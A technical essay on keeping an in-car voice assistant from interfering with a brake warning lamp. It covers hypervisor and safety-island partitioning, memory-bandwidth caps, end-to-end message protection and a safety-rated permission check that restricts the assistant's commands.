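For the fourth step, Analog Devices' *Freedom from Interference* ranks the choices for a chip that carries video from two cameras, a forward camera with an ASIL rating and a parking camera rated QM. The best protection is to separate the two channels physically, each with its own clock, power supply and memory, but this is expensive and usually feasible only in a new design. Alternatively, diagnostics on the chip can switch off a faulty parking channel, provided that the chipmaker developed that channel's circuits to an ASIL. Otherwise the computer that receives the video has to detect the damage. A carmaker that runs an assistant on a bought-in chip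 is similarly limited to the separation features that the chip already has.

Fault injection also has a limit. A partition requirement is usually negative, for example that no program may change another partition's memory. TASKING points out that it is hard to know when engineers have tested such a requirement enough, and that a successful test shows only that the system detects and handles interference, not that the software never attempts it. TASKING has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells a tool that searches code for such attempts, but the argument is sound. Developers need to review the partition settings and the architecture as well as run the tests.

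### The cockpit computer

An example AUTOSAR gives of a critical scenario in an instrument cluster is a brake failure indication that does not turn on. AUTOSAR says that infotainment partitions still require freedom from interference, but leaves this outside the scope of its Adaptive Platform, which is intended for high-performance processors. *Freedom from Interference Challenges for Adaptive Autosar Based Platform* (2025) reports significant challenges on this platform, in contrast to the robust mechanisms of the older Classic Platform. The team that puts the assistant and the lamp software on one chip therefore has to do the interference analysis itself.

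The table shows what the analysis might produce for the invented cockpit. The assistant runs under Linux in one virtual machine, and the lamp software runs under a small operating system in another.

| Shared resource | Postulated fault | Measure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main memory | The assistant writes to the lamp software's data | Memory partition | Review of settings; attempted writes to each protected area |
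| AI accelerator's memory access | The accelerator receives a wrong address | Address filter for the accelerator | Injected wrong addresses |
| Processor time | The assistant loops forever or floods the processor with interrupts | Reserved core for the lamp software; limit on interrupts | Timing analysis; lamp delay under overload |
| Memory bus and cache | A long answer slows the lamp software's memory access | Limit on the assistant's memory traffic | Lamp delay under maximum traffic |
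| Vehicle network interface | The assistant fills the queue, so brake messages arrive late | Separate queues; time-out that lights the lamp | Flooding test; deleted and delayed messages |
| Hypervisor and shared drivers | A request from the assistant crashes a driver | ASIL B hypervisor; watchdog | Supplier's safety documents; injected driver crash |
| Power and cooling | Heavy computation overheats the chip and shuts it down | Control that slows the assistant first | Full load at the highest permitted temperature |
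| Loudspeakers | The assistant talks over the warning chime | Safety-rated volume control | Sound measurements at full volume |

The interference in the overheating row is easy to overlook because the two programs exchange no data. AUTOSAR lists intense heating of one core as a way to shut down others, along with overloaded caches and floods of interrupts.

The developers can now write the argument out as a top claim with eight sub-claims.

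The top claim is that the voice assistant, whether working or failing, cannot prevent the brake warning lamp from lighting within one second of a loss of brake pressure, or drown out the warning chime.

1. The table includes every resource that the assistant and the lamp function share.
2. The assistant, its drivers and its accelerator cannot write to the lamp software's memory.
3. The lamp software gets enough processor time and memory access even when the assistant uses as much as it can.
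4. The assistant cannot block, alter or imitate a brake message without the lamp software detecting it.
5. The assistant cannot overheat the chip, overload its power supply or drown out the chime.
6. The mechanisms behind sub-claims 2 to 5 meet ASIL B or higher, and the assistant cannot change their settings.
7. When a mechanism detects interference, the lamp still lights within the one second.
8. The lamp software does not use any data from the assistant.

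Sub-claim 1 is the hardest to support, because a resource that the engineers have overlooked does not show up in any test result. The carmaker usually needs the chipmaker's help to find hidden resources, such as a buffer inside the memory controller. Sub-claim 3 is also difficult because, as AUTOSAR warns, high-performance processors are so complex that timing predictions can be very inaccurate. The developers should therefore measure the delay under the worst load they can create and leave a generous margin.

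Sub-claim 7 depends on the sum of three times. Suppose the lamp software normally needs 200 milliseconds to respond to a loss of brake pressure, the watchdog detects a stuck program after 150 milliseconds, and a restart takes 500 milliseconds. If the software gets stuck just as the pressure is lost, the lamp lights after 150 + 500 + 200 = 850 milliseconds, which is within the one-second limit. If a restart took 700 milliseconds, the total would be 1,050 milliseconds, and the measure would fail even though the watchdog worked correctly. The developers could then add a circuit that lights the lamp whenever the processor is restarting, but frequent restarts would cause false warnings, and drivers might learn to ignore the lamp.

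### Well-formed wrong data

The interference argument shows that the assistant cannot corrupt the safety function. It does not cover the case where the safety function uses wrong data that arrive on time, in the right format and with a correct checksum. Sub-claim 8 excludes this case, but a later change to the car can easily make that sub-claim false.

For example, the manufacturer might add a cabin camera and a neural network that estimates how bright the surroundings are. The lamp software uses the estimate to dim the lamp at night. If the network mistakes a dark dashboard for darkness outside on a sunny day, the lamp becomes too dim for the driver to see. Every test of the partitions would still pass, because the network has not altered the lamp software's memory, delayed its execution or corrupted a message.

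Message protection does not help, because it only checks that the message arrived as sent, and the value was already wrong when it was sent. A plausibility check can catch some wrong values. In ZVEI's example, the receiver rejects a speed of 0 km/h that arrives 20 milliseconds after a speed of 100 km/h, since no car can stop that fast. The receiver cannot reject a sudden change in brightness in the same way, because a car that enters a tunnel goes from sunlight to near darkness almost at once. A better solution is a fixed minimum brightness, high enough to read the lamp in full sun, so that the network can still adjust the lamp but cannot make it too dim to read.

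For the same reason, no partition can make up for a false "crossing empty" result from the junction cameras.

### The attempt to separate functions inside Linux

The cockpit design keeps the lamp software out of Linux. A carmaker could save effort by running it and the assistant as two programs under the same Linux system, but both would then depend on the kernel, the core of the operating system, which can write to any program's memory. The developers would have to develop the whole kernel to ASIL B or show that its unrated parts cannot interfere with the parts the lamp software needs.

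The ELISA project (Enabling Linux in Safety Applications), hosted by the Linux Foundation, looked for a way to make that second argument. *Architecture Working Group* (Gurvitz, 2021) described a method that the driver-assistance company Mobileye and the carmaker BMW developed. The group assigned safety requirements to the kernel's entry points, such as the calls that programs use to request memory. A tool then traced every function that each entry point could call, and each function inherited the entry point's ASIL. If several entry points could call the same function, it took the highest of their ASILs.

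The group then looked for places where functions with different ratings affected the same data. For example, a QM driver could change a data structure that an ASIL B function also relies on. A QM function could also pass a faulty value to an ASIL B function, which stores it and later uses it in a safety-related operation. The group planned to apply the method to a warning lamp in a car.

This approach has two weaknesses. Gurvitz described the resulting map of calls as "almost" full, so it could omit a function that causes harm, and that function would go unrated. Kernel functions also share much low-level code, so a few safety requirements may raise the rating of a large part of the kernel. In 2021 the group was still debating the concept, the use of the tool and the choice of entry points for the warning lamp.

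Verma and Benson, engineers at the software company Red Hat, examined in *Kernel cgroups and namespaces* whether two existing Linux features could help separate applications. Control groups limit how much processor time and memory a set of programs can use, and namespaces restrict what those programs can see. They left open whether these features can guarantee short delays, or stop one program from flooding another with messages over a permitted channel. Their design also assumes a kernel that already meets ASIL B, so it separates the applications but doesn't solve the problem that Gurvitz's group addressed.

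ELISA has not produced a finished argument for freedom from interference inside the kernel. Its Linux features group now investigates how isolation could fail, and ELISA Project's *Recap* (2026) states that the group's role is not to certify systems or build safety cases. At a workshop in London in June 2026, Alessandro Carminati of the chipmaker Nvidia showed why the problem is hard. Linux may place kernel data and an application's data next to each other in physical memory. In a controlled experiment, a kernel bug silently changed the application's data, including data the application could only read. Control groups and namespaces would not prevent this, because the kernel itself writes to the memory.

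ELISA Project's *Exploring Linux, Zephyr, and Xen in Safety-Critical Systems* also covers a narrower approach that Igor Stoppa, also of Nvidia, presented at the same workshop. Developers would qualify only the safety-relevant kernel functions and the mechanisms that protect them. The system would change its memory permissions depending on which thread or function is running, so unqualified kernel code could not write to protected data. A chain of monitors, ending in a hardware watchdog, would detect delays and crashes. Stoppa aims to make failures detectable but does not guarantee that the system keeps running. This would be enough for a brake lamp only if a separate circuit lights the lamp when Linux fails.

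ELISA is also working on designs that place critical tasks outside Linux. Its example system runs Linux and Zephyr, a small real-time operating system, in separate domains under the Xen hypervisor. In August 2026 Philipp Ahmann, who chairs the project's technical steering committee, said that ELISA does not aim to deliver a safety-certified version of Linux. The project is moving towards a similar Xen-based environment from Automotive Grade Linux so it can spend less time maintaining its own demonstrator and more on safety requirements. For a carmaker with a voice assistant and a brake lamp, the design with two operating systems is easier to defend today, because the lamp's safety argument depends on the hypervisor and a much smaller operating system, while the assistant can still use Linux and its wide range of drivers.

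## Partitioning processors, memory and accelerators

Running the lamp software and the assistant under separate operating systems on one chip is a compromise between cost and separation. Developers can instead give the lamp function its own computer, move it to a small safety processor inside the same chip, or run it alongside the assistant under one operating system. Each resource the two functions share adds a row to the dependent failure analysis, so sharing less shortens the interference argument.

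| Arrangement | What the functions still share | Main cost | Evidence still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate control unit | Vehicle power and network | Another chip, housing and set of cables | Behaviour when the network floods or the supply fails |
| Safety processor on the same chip | Silicon, package, cooling, external power | Little memory and computing power | Firewall settings; proof that the function uses only the safety processor's own resources |
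| Hypervisor with dedicated cores | Also main memory, caches and often the accelerator | Cores that sit partly idle; integration work | Hypervisor's safety documents; review of settings; timing under load |
| Processes under one operating system | Also the kernel and its drivers | Little hardware, much analysis | An interference argument for the kernel |

### From separate computers to separate processes

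With a separate control unit, the assistant's computer can crash, overheat or slow down without affecting the lamp's processor. The developers still have to analyse the network and the power supply. The junction has this arrangement if the camera network runs on one computer in the cabinet and the signal controller runs on another. The extra unit adds to the cost of every car, which is why manufacturers combine functions on one chip.

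A safety processor, often called a safety island, provides much of this separation within one chip. Texas Instruments gives the island in its Jacinto chips its own voltage, clock, reset and peripherals, so it can keep working while the main processor hangs or restarts. Many safety processors also use lockstep, in which two identical cores execute the same instructions and a comparator detects any difference. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026) describes lockstep as the dominant mechanism for ASIL D.

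A safety island can read a brake message and switch on a lamp, but it usually lacks the processing power to draw a modern instrument display. If the carmaker shows the brake warning as a symbol on the same screen as the map, the graphics processor becomes part of the safety function. A separate light, or a simple display circuit that the island controls, keeps the graphics processor out of it.

A hypervisor can partition hardware without a separate safety processor. The simplest kind, a static partitioning hypervisor, gives each virtual machine fixed processor cores, memory regions and devices at start-up. *A code-level survey of CPU scheduling mechanisms in open-source embedded hypervisors* (2026) notes that virtual machines then never compete for a core, and that the hypervisor can be small because it makes no scheduling decisions at run time. The Xen hypervisor is an exception because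 administrators can still add, remove or move virtual machines while it runs. A safety case that relies on fixed partitions in Xen therefore has to show that nobody can do this in a car on the road.

A hypervisor's privileged code can override every boundary between partitions, so someone has to review it, and less code is easier to review. Elektrobit's *Streamlining functional safety on your automotive software platform with EB corbos Hypervisor* puts the hypervisor's privileged code at about 10,000 lines, compared with more than a million for Linux. Elektrobit developed the hypervisor to ASIL B as a "safety element out of context", without a particular car in mind, so the carmaker must check that Elektrobit's assumptions hold in its own design.

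*Monitoring Vulnerabilities in Next-Generation Automotive Operating Systems* (2026) lists four hypervisors with ASIL D status, including QNX and PikeOS, but finds no recognised automotive certification for Automotive Grade Linux or Zephyr. A carmaker that copies ELISA's example system would therefore have to build its own safety argument for Zephyr. The engineering company Promwad warns in *Mixed-Criticality Scheduling on Shared SoCs* that even an ASIL D certificate may cover only memory protection and scheduling, and advises developers to read the safety manual for the exact release and configuration.

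Processes under one operating system are the weakest option, as ELISA's work on the Linux kernel shows.

### How the hardware enforces the boundaries

A memory management unit translates the addresses that a program uses into physical addresses. If the assistant's translation table has no entry for the lamp's memory, the assistant cannot reach that memory. A hypervisor adds a second stage of translation. Linux controls the first table, which covers its own programs, and the hypervisor controls the second, which limits what Linux itself can reach. An error in the Linux kernel can then corrupt anything in the assistant's virtual machine but nothing outside it.

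These tables apply to the processor cores. A separate translation unit, called an IOMMU, usually filters the AI accelerator's memory accesses, and network cards and camera interfaces need one as well. The hypervisor must also control which core receives each device's interrupts, or a faulty device could keep interrupting the lamp's core.

A bus firewall compares each transaction's address, direction and other attributes with preset rules before the transaction reaches a memory or peripheral. In the Jacinto chips, firewalls can block less critical parts of the chip from accessing the safety cores and their memory. The check still works if a translation table contains a mistake, provided that the assistant's side cannot change the firewall rules.

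Developers also need to show when the protection starts. *Jiao* (2026) describes how Jailhouse, a static partitioning hypervisor, takes control only after Linux has booted. Before that, Linux can write anywhere. The lamp software should therefore start from a fresh, checked copy once the partitions are active, and the carmaker has to decide what the lamp shows until then.

Watchdogs and time budgets limit delays, but both have weaknesses. If a watchdog runs from the same clock as the task it monitors, a slow clock delays both and the watchdog may miss the delay. A watchdog on the safety island, with a separate clock, avoids this. A task's time budget keeps running down while its core waits for data from memory, so heavy memory traffic from the assistant can make the lamp task exceed its budget while the assistant stays within its own. The operating system would then stop the lamp task, even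 though the assistant caused the delay.

### Why neural networks strain these partitions

Memory protection controls which addresses a program can reach, but not how often the program uses the memory assigned to it, and neural networks use theirs heavily. A language model normally reads all its weights to produce each token (a word or part of a word). In *Ripple*, Zhang and Ma (2026) give 15.2 GB per token for a model with eight billion parameters. The robot perception and control tasks they ran on the processor cores moved at most 1.6 GB per cycle. Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a computer module for robots and other machines, can transfer at most 205 GB a second, so this model could not exceed about 13 tokens a second on it even if nothing else used the memory. The model therefore tends to use all the bandwidth available to it.

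Zhang and Ma ran a language model on Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small desktop computer whose processor cores and graphics processor share one memory. While the model generated text, tasks on the processor cores took 1.7 to 2.5 times as long as they did alone. The same tasks did not slow down on a server whose graphics processor has its own memory. The graphics processor seems to slow the cores because it can have thousands of memory requests waiting at once, whereas a core can have only a few. Restricting the model to 8 of the graphics processor's 48 computing units hardly reduced the slowdown. The DGX Spark is not an automotive computer, but it has the same memory bandwidth as Jetson Thor, the successor to Orin.

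Tasks also compete for the shared cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. A neural network can push out the safety task's data, which the task must then fetch again from main memory. Developers can reserve part of the cache for a task, but Pradhan, Ottaviano and colleagues (2025) found mixed results in *Arm DynamIQ Shared Unit and Real-Time*. On a Rockchip RK3568, a motion-tracking program took up to 1.28 times as long when another core read large amounts of data, and reserving half the cache for the program reduced this to 1.08. When the other core wrote data instead, the slowdown was 1.59 without partitions, 1.63 with half the cache reserved and 2.8 with a quarter reserved. A smaller cache share also makes the interfering program access main memory more often, which moves the contention to the memory controller.

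Dedicated cores do not prevent interference either. Orin's twelve cores form three clusters, each with its own cache, and all three share a larger system cache. Pradhan and colleagues saw interference even between programs on different clusters.

The accelerator causes further difficulty if the safety function also uses it. Nvidia's Multi-Process Service divides a graphics processor's computing units among programs, but according to *Taming GPU Underutilization via Static Partitioning and Fine-grained CPU Offloading* (2026), the programs still share its memory and cache, and an error in one can affect the others. Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU divides the memory as well. That study used it on a data-centre processor, where the division is fixed while programs are running. For the cockpit, it is simpler to keep the lamp function off the accelerator.

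### Measured slowdowns and bandwidth caps

*H-MBR* (Oliveira, Costa and colleagues, 2025) measured contention on a Zynq UltraScale+, a chip family that AMD also sells in automotive-grade versions. One of the chip's four processor cores ran Linux and a set of automotive benchmarks. The other three, in a separate virtual machine, constantly wrote to a buffer as large as the shared cache. Although the hypervisor gave each virtual machine its own cores and memory, an image-processing benchmark took up to 2.3 times as long as it did alone.

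They then added a bandwidth cap to the hypervisor. A hardware counter in each core counts memory accesses, and when a core has used up its budget, the hypervisor idles it until a timer starts the next period. With the interfering virtual machine limited to 100 accesses every 10 microseconds, the benchmark took 1.45 times as long as it did alone. With a limit of 50, it ran almost as fast as it did alone. The cap adds practically no overhead on the safety side. On the interfering side, the timer interrupts used 14.3 percent of the processor time with a period of 1 microsecond but less than 1 percent with a period of 10 microseconds.

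The interference in this experiment came from processor cores, and the cap does not cover graphics processors or AI accelerators, which Oliveira and colleagues leave to future work. A chip needs a regulator on the bus to limit the traffic of an assistant that runs on an accelerator. *Development of an Energy-Efficient and Real-Time Data Movement Strategy* (2026) presents a regulator for a research chip that controls traffic from both machine-learning accelerators and processor cores, with budgets that it can renew every 100 clock cycles. Commercial chips offer less control. Arm has specified hardware controls for cache and bandwidth, called MPAM, but *Multi-Objective Memory Bandwidth Regulation and Cache Partitioning for Multicore Real-Time Systems* (2025) reports that no off-the-shelf platform was known to have them, and the firmware on the DGX Spark leaves them disabled.

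Software can impose a cap without special hardware if the chip has suitable counters. *ROSGuard* (Altonaga Puente, Mezzetti and colleagues, 2025) used a controller program on a Jetson AGX Orin to pause less important programs when they exceeded their share. With a cap of 10 percent or less of the measurable bandwidth, the protected program ran at nearly its normal speed, while the capped one became considerably slower. The controller needed up to 200 microseconds to react after it received a reading above the limit. Because it runs on ordinary Linux, it could not protect an ASIL B lamp on its own.

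A cap on total bandwidth can also fail to prevent the worst case. Main memory consists of many banks that work in parallel, but each bank handles one request at a time. If every request goes to a different row of the same bank, each must wait for a full row cycle, typically 45 to 65 nanoseconds. Sullivan, Mamandipoor and colleagues (2026) call the resulting rate the guaranteed bandwidth in *Per-Bank Memory Bandwidth Regulation for Predictable and Performant Real-Time Systems*. On the AGX Orin they measured about 1 GB a second, half a percent of the peak. On a Raspberry Pi 5, three cores writing to a single bank slowed a program on the fourth by a factor of 88, although together they wrote less than 440 MB a second.

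Sullivan and colleagues designed a regulator that counts accesses to each bank separately. In a simulated chip, single-bank writes slowed the protected program by a factor of about 6.2, and the regulator reduced that factor to 1.1. On average, ordinary programs on the other cores ran 5.74 times as fast as under an equally protective cap that did not distinguish between banks.

A neural network is unlikely to concentrate its traffic on one bank, so measurements with the real assistant will usually be much better than the worst case. But they cover only the model, memory layout and driver version tested. For the ASIL B lamp, a measured limit with a generous margin may be defensible if a separate circuit also lights the lamp when the task misses its deadline. Steering needs a guaranteed limit because it has no such simple fallback.

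### A timing example

A safety task that takes 4 ms when it runs alone and must finish within 10 ms will miss its deadline if it slows down by more than a factor of 10 / 4 = 2.5. If the developers reserve 2 ms for interrupts and the hypervisor's work, 8 ms remain and the limit falls to 8 / 4 = 2. Zhang and Ma measured slowdowns of 1.7 to 2.5, some below this limit and some above it. A task as sensitive as the worst benchmark on the Zynq chip would need 4 × 2.3 = 9.2 ms without an access budget, which uses more than half of the reserve. With the budget of 100 accesses, it would need 5.8 ms.

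These figures come from other chips and programs, so they show only that the risk is real. A cap for the worst case needs these assumptions:

- The task has its own core and its own share of the cache, so other programs do not add to its cache misses.
- Each 64-byte transfer by anything else on the chip delays the task by at most one row cycle of 60 nanoseconds, the value that Sullivan and colleagues estimate for Orin.
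- The cap covers all other memory traffic, including the accelerator, the cameras and the display.
- The processor clock does not slow down.

After the reserve, other traffic may delay the task by 10 − 4 − 2 = 4 ms. That allows 4 ms / 60 ns, or about 66,700 transfers, in each 10 ms window. At 64 bytes each, they amount to 4.27 MB, so the cap is 427 MB a second. In general,

cap = 64 bytes × (deadline − time alone − reserve) / (row cycle × deadline)

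If the regulator renews the budget every millisecond, a 10 ms window can overlap 11 periods, which lowers the cap slightly, to about 6,060 transfers per period. A slow reaction has a larger effect, because if the regulator stops the assistant 200 microseconds late in every period, the extra delay can reach 11 × 0.2 = 2.2 ms, more than the whole reserve.

The formula can also give a cap that is too high. For the chip Sullivan and colleagues simulated, which has a row cycle of 47 nanoseconds, it gives about 124 MB a second for a slowdown of 10 percent, but they found they needed a cap of 53 MB a second. Their regulator counts only reads, and a write normally causes a read as well, which probably explains most of the difference. Developers should find out what their chip's counter counts, and test the cap with the most harmful traffic they can generate.

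More seriously, an assistant cannot work under such a cap. At 427 MB a second, the model that reads 15.2 GB per token would take about 36 seconds to generate each token. A smaller or compressed model would still be far too slow.

One solution is to pause the model while the safety task runs. Generating one token on the DGX Spark takes about 70 ms, which is too long for the task to wait, but Zhang and Ma's scheduler can pause the model between layers. If a model has 36 equal layers, each takes about 2 ms. Even if the safety task made no progress until the current layer ended, it would finish after 2 + 4 = 6 ms, which leaves the reserve intact. If the task runs once every 100 ms, the model loses less than a tenth of its time. However, the software that holds back the next layer would need an ASIL B rating. Zhang and Ma built their scheduler for robots, with a target of at most 2 percent missed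 deadlines. A safety case would also need a limit on how many deadlines in a row the task can miss.

It is usually better to move a task as small as brake-lamp control to the safety island and keep its code and data in the island's private memory. The assistant can then use the full bandwidth of the main memory without delaying the lamp. The bandwidth calculation is still necessary for safety functions too large for the island, such as camera-based emergency braking.

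### Common causes that remain

Partitions inside a chip do not protect against a failure of something the whole chip depends on. The safety island may have its own voltage supply, but the same power chip or car battery often feeds both that supply and the one for the rest of the chip. Separate clocks may also come from one crystal. The developers have to trace each supply and clock back to its source and show what the lamp does when that source fails.

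Heat slows a chip long before it shuts the chip down. Zhang and Ma report that small AI computers lower their clock speed when they get hot, by rules that the manufacturer does not disclose. At half the normal clock speed, a 4 ms task that mostly computes will take about 8 ms, which uses up all the time before the reserve even without memory contention. Altonaga Puente and colleagues fixed the maximum core frequency for their tests, so their results do not show this effect. Power limits can affect timing in a similar way. *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* (2026) describes moving an experiment from the small Orin Nano to the AGX Orin, which has twice the maximum power, to see how well programs on the graphics processor could be kept apart when power was not the limiting factor. In the cockpit, the full-load test at the highest permitted temperature should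 therefore also measure the lamp's delay.

A defect in the silicon or package can damage the island and the main processor together. Lockstep can detect a fault that affects only one of the two cores. If both cores contain the same design error, they produce the same wrong result and the comparator detects no difference. Running one core a few clock cycles behind the other helps against a brief voltage disturbance because it hits the cores at different instructions, but the delay does not help against a design error.

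The usual protection is a small supervisor chip outside the main one, with its own oscillator and voltage monitoring. If the main chip stops sending the expected signal, the supervisor lights the brake lamp directly. Both the supervisor and the lamp need power that survives the failures the supervisor is meant to detect. Similarly, a failed power supply or a blocked fan on a hot day can disable two separate computers in the same cabinet at the junction.

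## Partitioning communication and limiting what a model can command

Two computers with separate power and cooling can still disturb each other through the messages they exchange, and so can two virtual machines on one chip. The lamp software must receive brake messages intact and on time. If the assistant is also allowed to operate parts of the car, the developers have to limit what its messages can make the car do.

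### Message faults and the fields that reveal them

Counters, checksums and similar fields in a message are known as end-to-end protection, because they cover everything between the sending and the receiving software, including drivers, network chips, cables and other computers. AUTOSAR's *E2E Protocol Specification* (2024) describes the method as adequate for requirements up to ASIL D, and allows it between virtual machines on the same chip as well as between control units. It matches faults to fields roughly as follows:

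| Fault | What reveals it |
|---|---|
| Loss | The counter skips a number |
| Repetition | The counter shows the same number again |
| Wrong order | The counter jumps |
| Delay, or a blocked channel | The counter stops changing, and the receiver times out |
| Insertion of an extra message, or a wrong address | The data ID does not match |
| False sender | The data ID or the checksum does not match |
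| Corruption | The checksum does not match |
| Different data for different receivers | The checksum fails at one of them |
| Some receivers get nothing | Their counters skip or stop |

Each message in the car, such as "brake pressure", must have a unique number called the data ID. If only one control unit sends a message, its data ID also identifies the sender. Several programs may send the same kind of request to one controller, so AUTOSAR has variants with a separate source ID for each program. AUTOSAR's *Specification of Module E2E Transformer* (2025) records a rework of the protection for such requests, so developers should check which release their software follows.

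The counter rises by one with each message and returns to zero after its maximum. The receiver can accept a small gap, because a lost brake message does little harm if the next one follows 20 milliseconds later. To decide when the channel has failed, the receiver looks at its last *N* checks and requires at least *M* good ones. AUTOSAR gives the condition

*N* − *M* ≤ detection time / message interval

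With an interval of 20 milliseconds and a detection time of 100 milliseconds, *N* − *M* can be at most 5. A receiver that requires three good results out of eight meets this condition. If every check fails from some point on, the receiver declares the channel invalid at the sixth failure, 100 milliseconds after the first.

This works only for messages that the receiver expects at regular intervals. The assistant sends a request only when someone speaks, so the receiver may not notice a lost one. That is acceptable as long as no safety function depends on receiving the request.

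AUTOSAR requires developers to show that the fields they choose suit their network. It supplies no safety case or dependent failure analysis, so using the AUTOSAR library is only the start of a safety argument.

### What a checksum can show

If a fault replaces a message with random bits, a checksum of *k* bits still matches with probability 1/2^*k*, whichever formula the engineers choose. Koopman, Driscoll and Hall explain this in *Selection of Cyclic Redundancy Code and Checksum Algorithms* (2015), a report for the US aviation regulator. For 32 bits, the chance is about 1 in 4.3 billion. If a broken channel delivered 50 random messages a second, one would pass a 32-bit checksum about every 2.7 years, but an 8-bit checksum about every five seconds. A receiver should therefore stop trusting a channel after a limited number of checksum errors, as AUTOSAR requires, instead of discarding the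 bad messages and using the rest indefinitely.

Electrical noise usually changes only a few bits, and the choice of checksum formula affects which of these errors are detected. *Large-Block Modular Addition Checksum Algorithms* (2023) compares checksums at an error rate of one bit in a million. At that rate, about 1 in 3,900 messages of 32 bytes contains a single wrong bit, and about 1 in 31 million contains two. AUTOSAR's formats with an 8-bit checksum detect every single-bit error in a message of this length but can miss some double-bit errors. AUTOSAR therefore tells developers who use these formats to ensure that a single undetected wrong message cannot violate a safety goal. The lamp software can meet this condition by requiring several consecutive "pressure normal" messages before it switches the lamp off.

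A checksum cannot detect a value that was already wrong when it was sent, such as the reading of a stuck pressure sensor or a junction's warning about the wrong lane.

### Separating the networks

End-to-end protection can reveal that a channel is blocked, but it can't deliver the blocked messages. On a CAN bus, the shared wiring that most cars use for control messages, every unit receives every message and any unit can send under any identifier. When two units start to send at once, the message with the lower identifier goes first. An assistant on the same bus as the brakes could therefore delay brake messages by sending a stream of messages with lower identifiers. Putting the driving functions on separate buses from the assistant prevents this.

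The cockpit still needs some data from those buses, such as the speed. A gateway is a computer that connects to each network and forwards only the messages on a list. The list should cover each direction separately and set a maximum rate for each message. Developers can treat forwarding and blocking differently in the safety case. End-to-end protection lets the receiver detect most forwarding errors, including misrouted messages. But if the gateway fails to block the assistant's traffic, the systems behind it may not detect the failure, so the blocking function needs the highest ASIL among the functions it protects.

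A one-way link is stronger because its hardware has no return path. For example, the driving side may have only an optical transmitter and the cockpit side only a receiver. The assistant can read the speed, but no software error in the cockpit can send anything back over that link. The sender gets no acknowledgements, so it must repeat its data regularly. This works for a speed display, but a command from the cockpit needs a separate, narrow channel in the other direction.

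Vehicle Ethernet uses switches, which can send each message only to the units that need it, but messages leaving through the same port still have to wait for one another. A full-size Ethernet frame occupies a link of 100 megabits a second for about 0.12 milliseconds. If a brake message joins a queue behind 500 such frames from the assistant, it leaves about 60 milliseconds late. If it has its own higher-priority queue, it waits for at most the one frame already being sent. The switch can also limit how much traffic it accepts from each source and drop the excess. Developers should set this limit in the switch, because a limit inside the assistant's virtual machine fails when the software there fails.

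### A fixed list of commands

In ZVEI's steering-lock example, one piece of software requests the lock and another operates it. ZVEI's analysis requires no safety measure against a mistaken request, because the software that operates the lock acts only when the car is standing still. That software has to be simple, and its developers have to build and test it to ASIL D.

The cockpit assistant can work in the same way. The language model proposes a command from a short list, and conventional safety-rated software, here called the permission check, carries it out or refuses it. The permission check can run on the chip's safety island, out of the assistant's reach. A request contains only a command number and a value, so the model has no way to send free text or an instruction of its own invention. The list might look like this:

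| Command | Permitted values | Required vehicle state | Minimum interval | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set cabin temperature | 16 to 28 °C | Any | 2 seconds | None |
| Open a window | One of four windows | Child lock off for rear windows | 5 seconds | None |
| Set cruising speed | 30 km/h up to the cruise control's maximum | Cruise control on | 5 seconds | Steering-wheel button |
| Open the tailgate | None | Standing still, in Park | 10 seconds | Steering-wheel button |

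The model cannot command a window to close because of the risk to a child's arm. It cannot command steering or braking either, since a model that controls them needs a different safety argument. The minimum interval between commands stops a model that is stuck in a loop from moving a motor back and forth or showing the driver one prompt after another.

The permission check takes its ASIL from the worst outcome it has to prevent. The vehicle speed and the button signal need end-to-end protection and must not pass through the assistant's software. The request needs less protection, because a fault that turns one valid request into another does no more harm than a wrong request from the model, which the permission check has to handle anyway.

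### Two requests

At 80 km/h, with the temperature set to 20 °C, the driver says "I'm cold" and the model proposes 23 °C. The permission check finds that the command is on the list, the value is in range, and the last request came more than two seconds ago. The command has no speed condition and needs no confirmation, so the check passes the new setting to the climate control. It would also have passed 16 °C if the model had misunderstood the driver. The driver would then get colder and turn the dial. The developers can accept that error, but they should not add a command to switch off the windscreen heating, because a misted windscreen blocks the driver's view.

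Later, a child in the back says "open the boot", and the model proposes to open the tailgate. The speed message is valid and shows 80 km/h, so the permission check rejects the proposal. It doesn't ask the driver to confirm, because a driver who presses the button out of habit should not be able to open the tailgate at that speed. Safety-rated software then shows a fixed message, "The tailgate opens only when the car is parked."

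The permission check also deletes the request. If it kept the request until the conditions were met, the tailgate could open when the driver parks, while someone is standing behind it. At a red light the speed is zero but the car is not in Park, so a new request would fail too. If the speed messages stop or fail their checks, the permission check treats the car as moving. It may take 100 milliseconds to detect the failure, but a car that accelerates at 3 metres per second squared gains only about 1 km/h in that time.

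### The claims and what breaks them

The top claim is that no request from the assistant can create an unacceptable risk through the car's motors, brakes or other actuators. It rests on four sub-claims:

1. Every path from the assistant to an actuator goes through the permission check.
2. The permission check refuses any request that breaks a rule, and any request that it cannot assess because the speed or the confirmation is missing.
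3. The assistant cannot change the permission check, its list, the speed message or the button signal.
4. No sequence of permitted commands creates an unacceptable risk, even at the worst moment.

Testing can support the second sub-claim unusually well. If the command number and the value take one byte each, there are 65,536 possible requests. Testing all of them in 12 combinations of speed, gear and confirmation would require 786,432 tests, which would take a little over two hours at 10 milliseconds each. Engineers could not test every sentence a driver might say to a language model. The rule on minimum intervals depends on earlier requests, so engineers have to support it with a code review and tests of selected sequences.

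A new command can make the fourth sub-claim false even if all the old tests still pass. If a product team adds "switch off the headlights" without a speed condition, the permission check would apply the new list correctly and still let the headlights go off while the car is moving on a dark country road. Each new command therefore needs its own hazard analysis, which should also cover its combinations with existing commands. This is a good reason to keep the list short, since four commands form six pairs and ten form 45.

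Free text on the screen affects the driver without passing through the permission check. The model could announce that the tailgate is closed when it is open. It could also show "Press the button to hear your message" while a request for a higher cruising speed is waiting for confirmation, and the driver would then approve the higher speed by mistake. The confirmation counts as evidence only if safety-rated software writes the prompt, shows the actual command and value, and keeps the assistant's text off that part of the screen. The top claim covers only actuators, so the developers need a separate argument for whatever else the assistant tells the driver.

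A cloud connection can make the first sub-claim false without any change to the cockpit software. Many manufacturers let owners unlock the car or start the heating from a phone, which sends the command through a server to a radio unit in the car. If the assistant's cloud service gains access to that server, its requests may reach the door locks without going through the permission check. Sending remote commands through the same check prevents this. A gateway also offers little protection if the cockpit side can reprogram it. In 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek entered a Jeep Cherokee's entertainment system over the mobile network, rewrote the software of a chip that connected it to the car's internal network, and sent messages that affected the brakes and steering.

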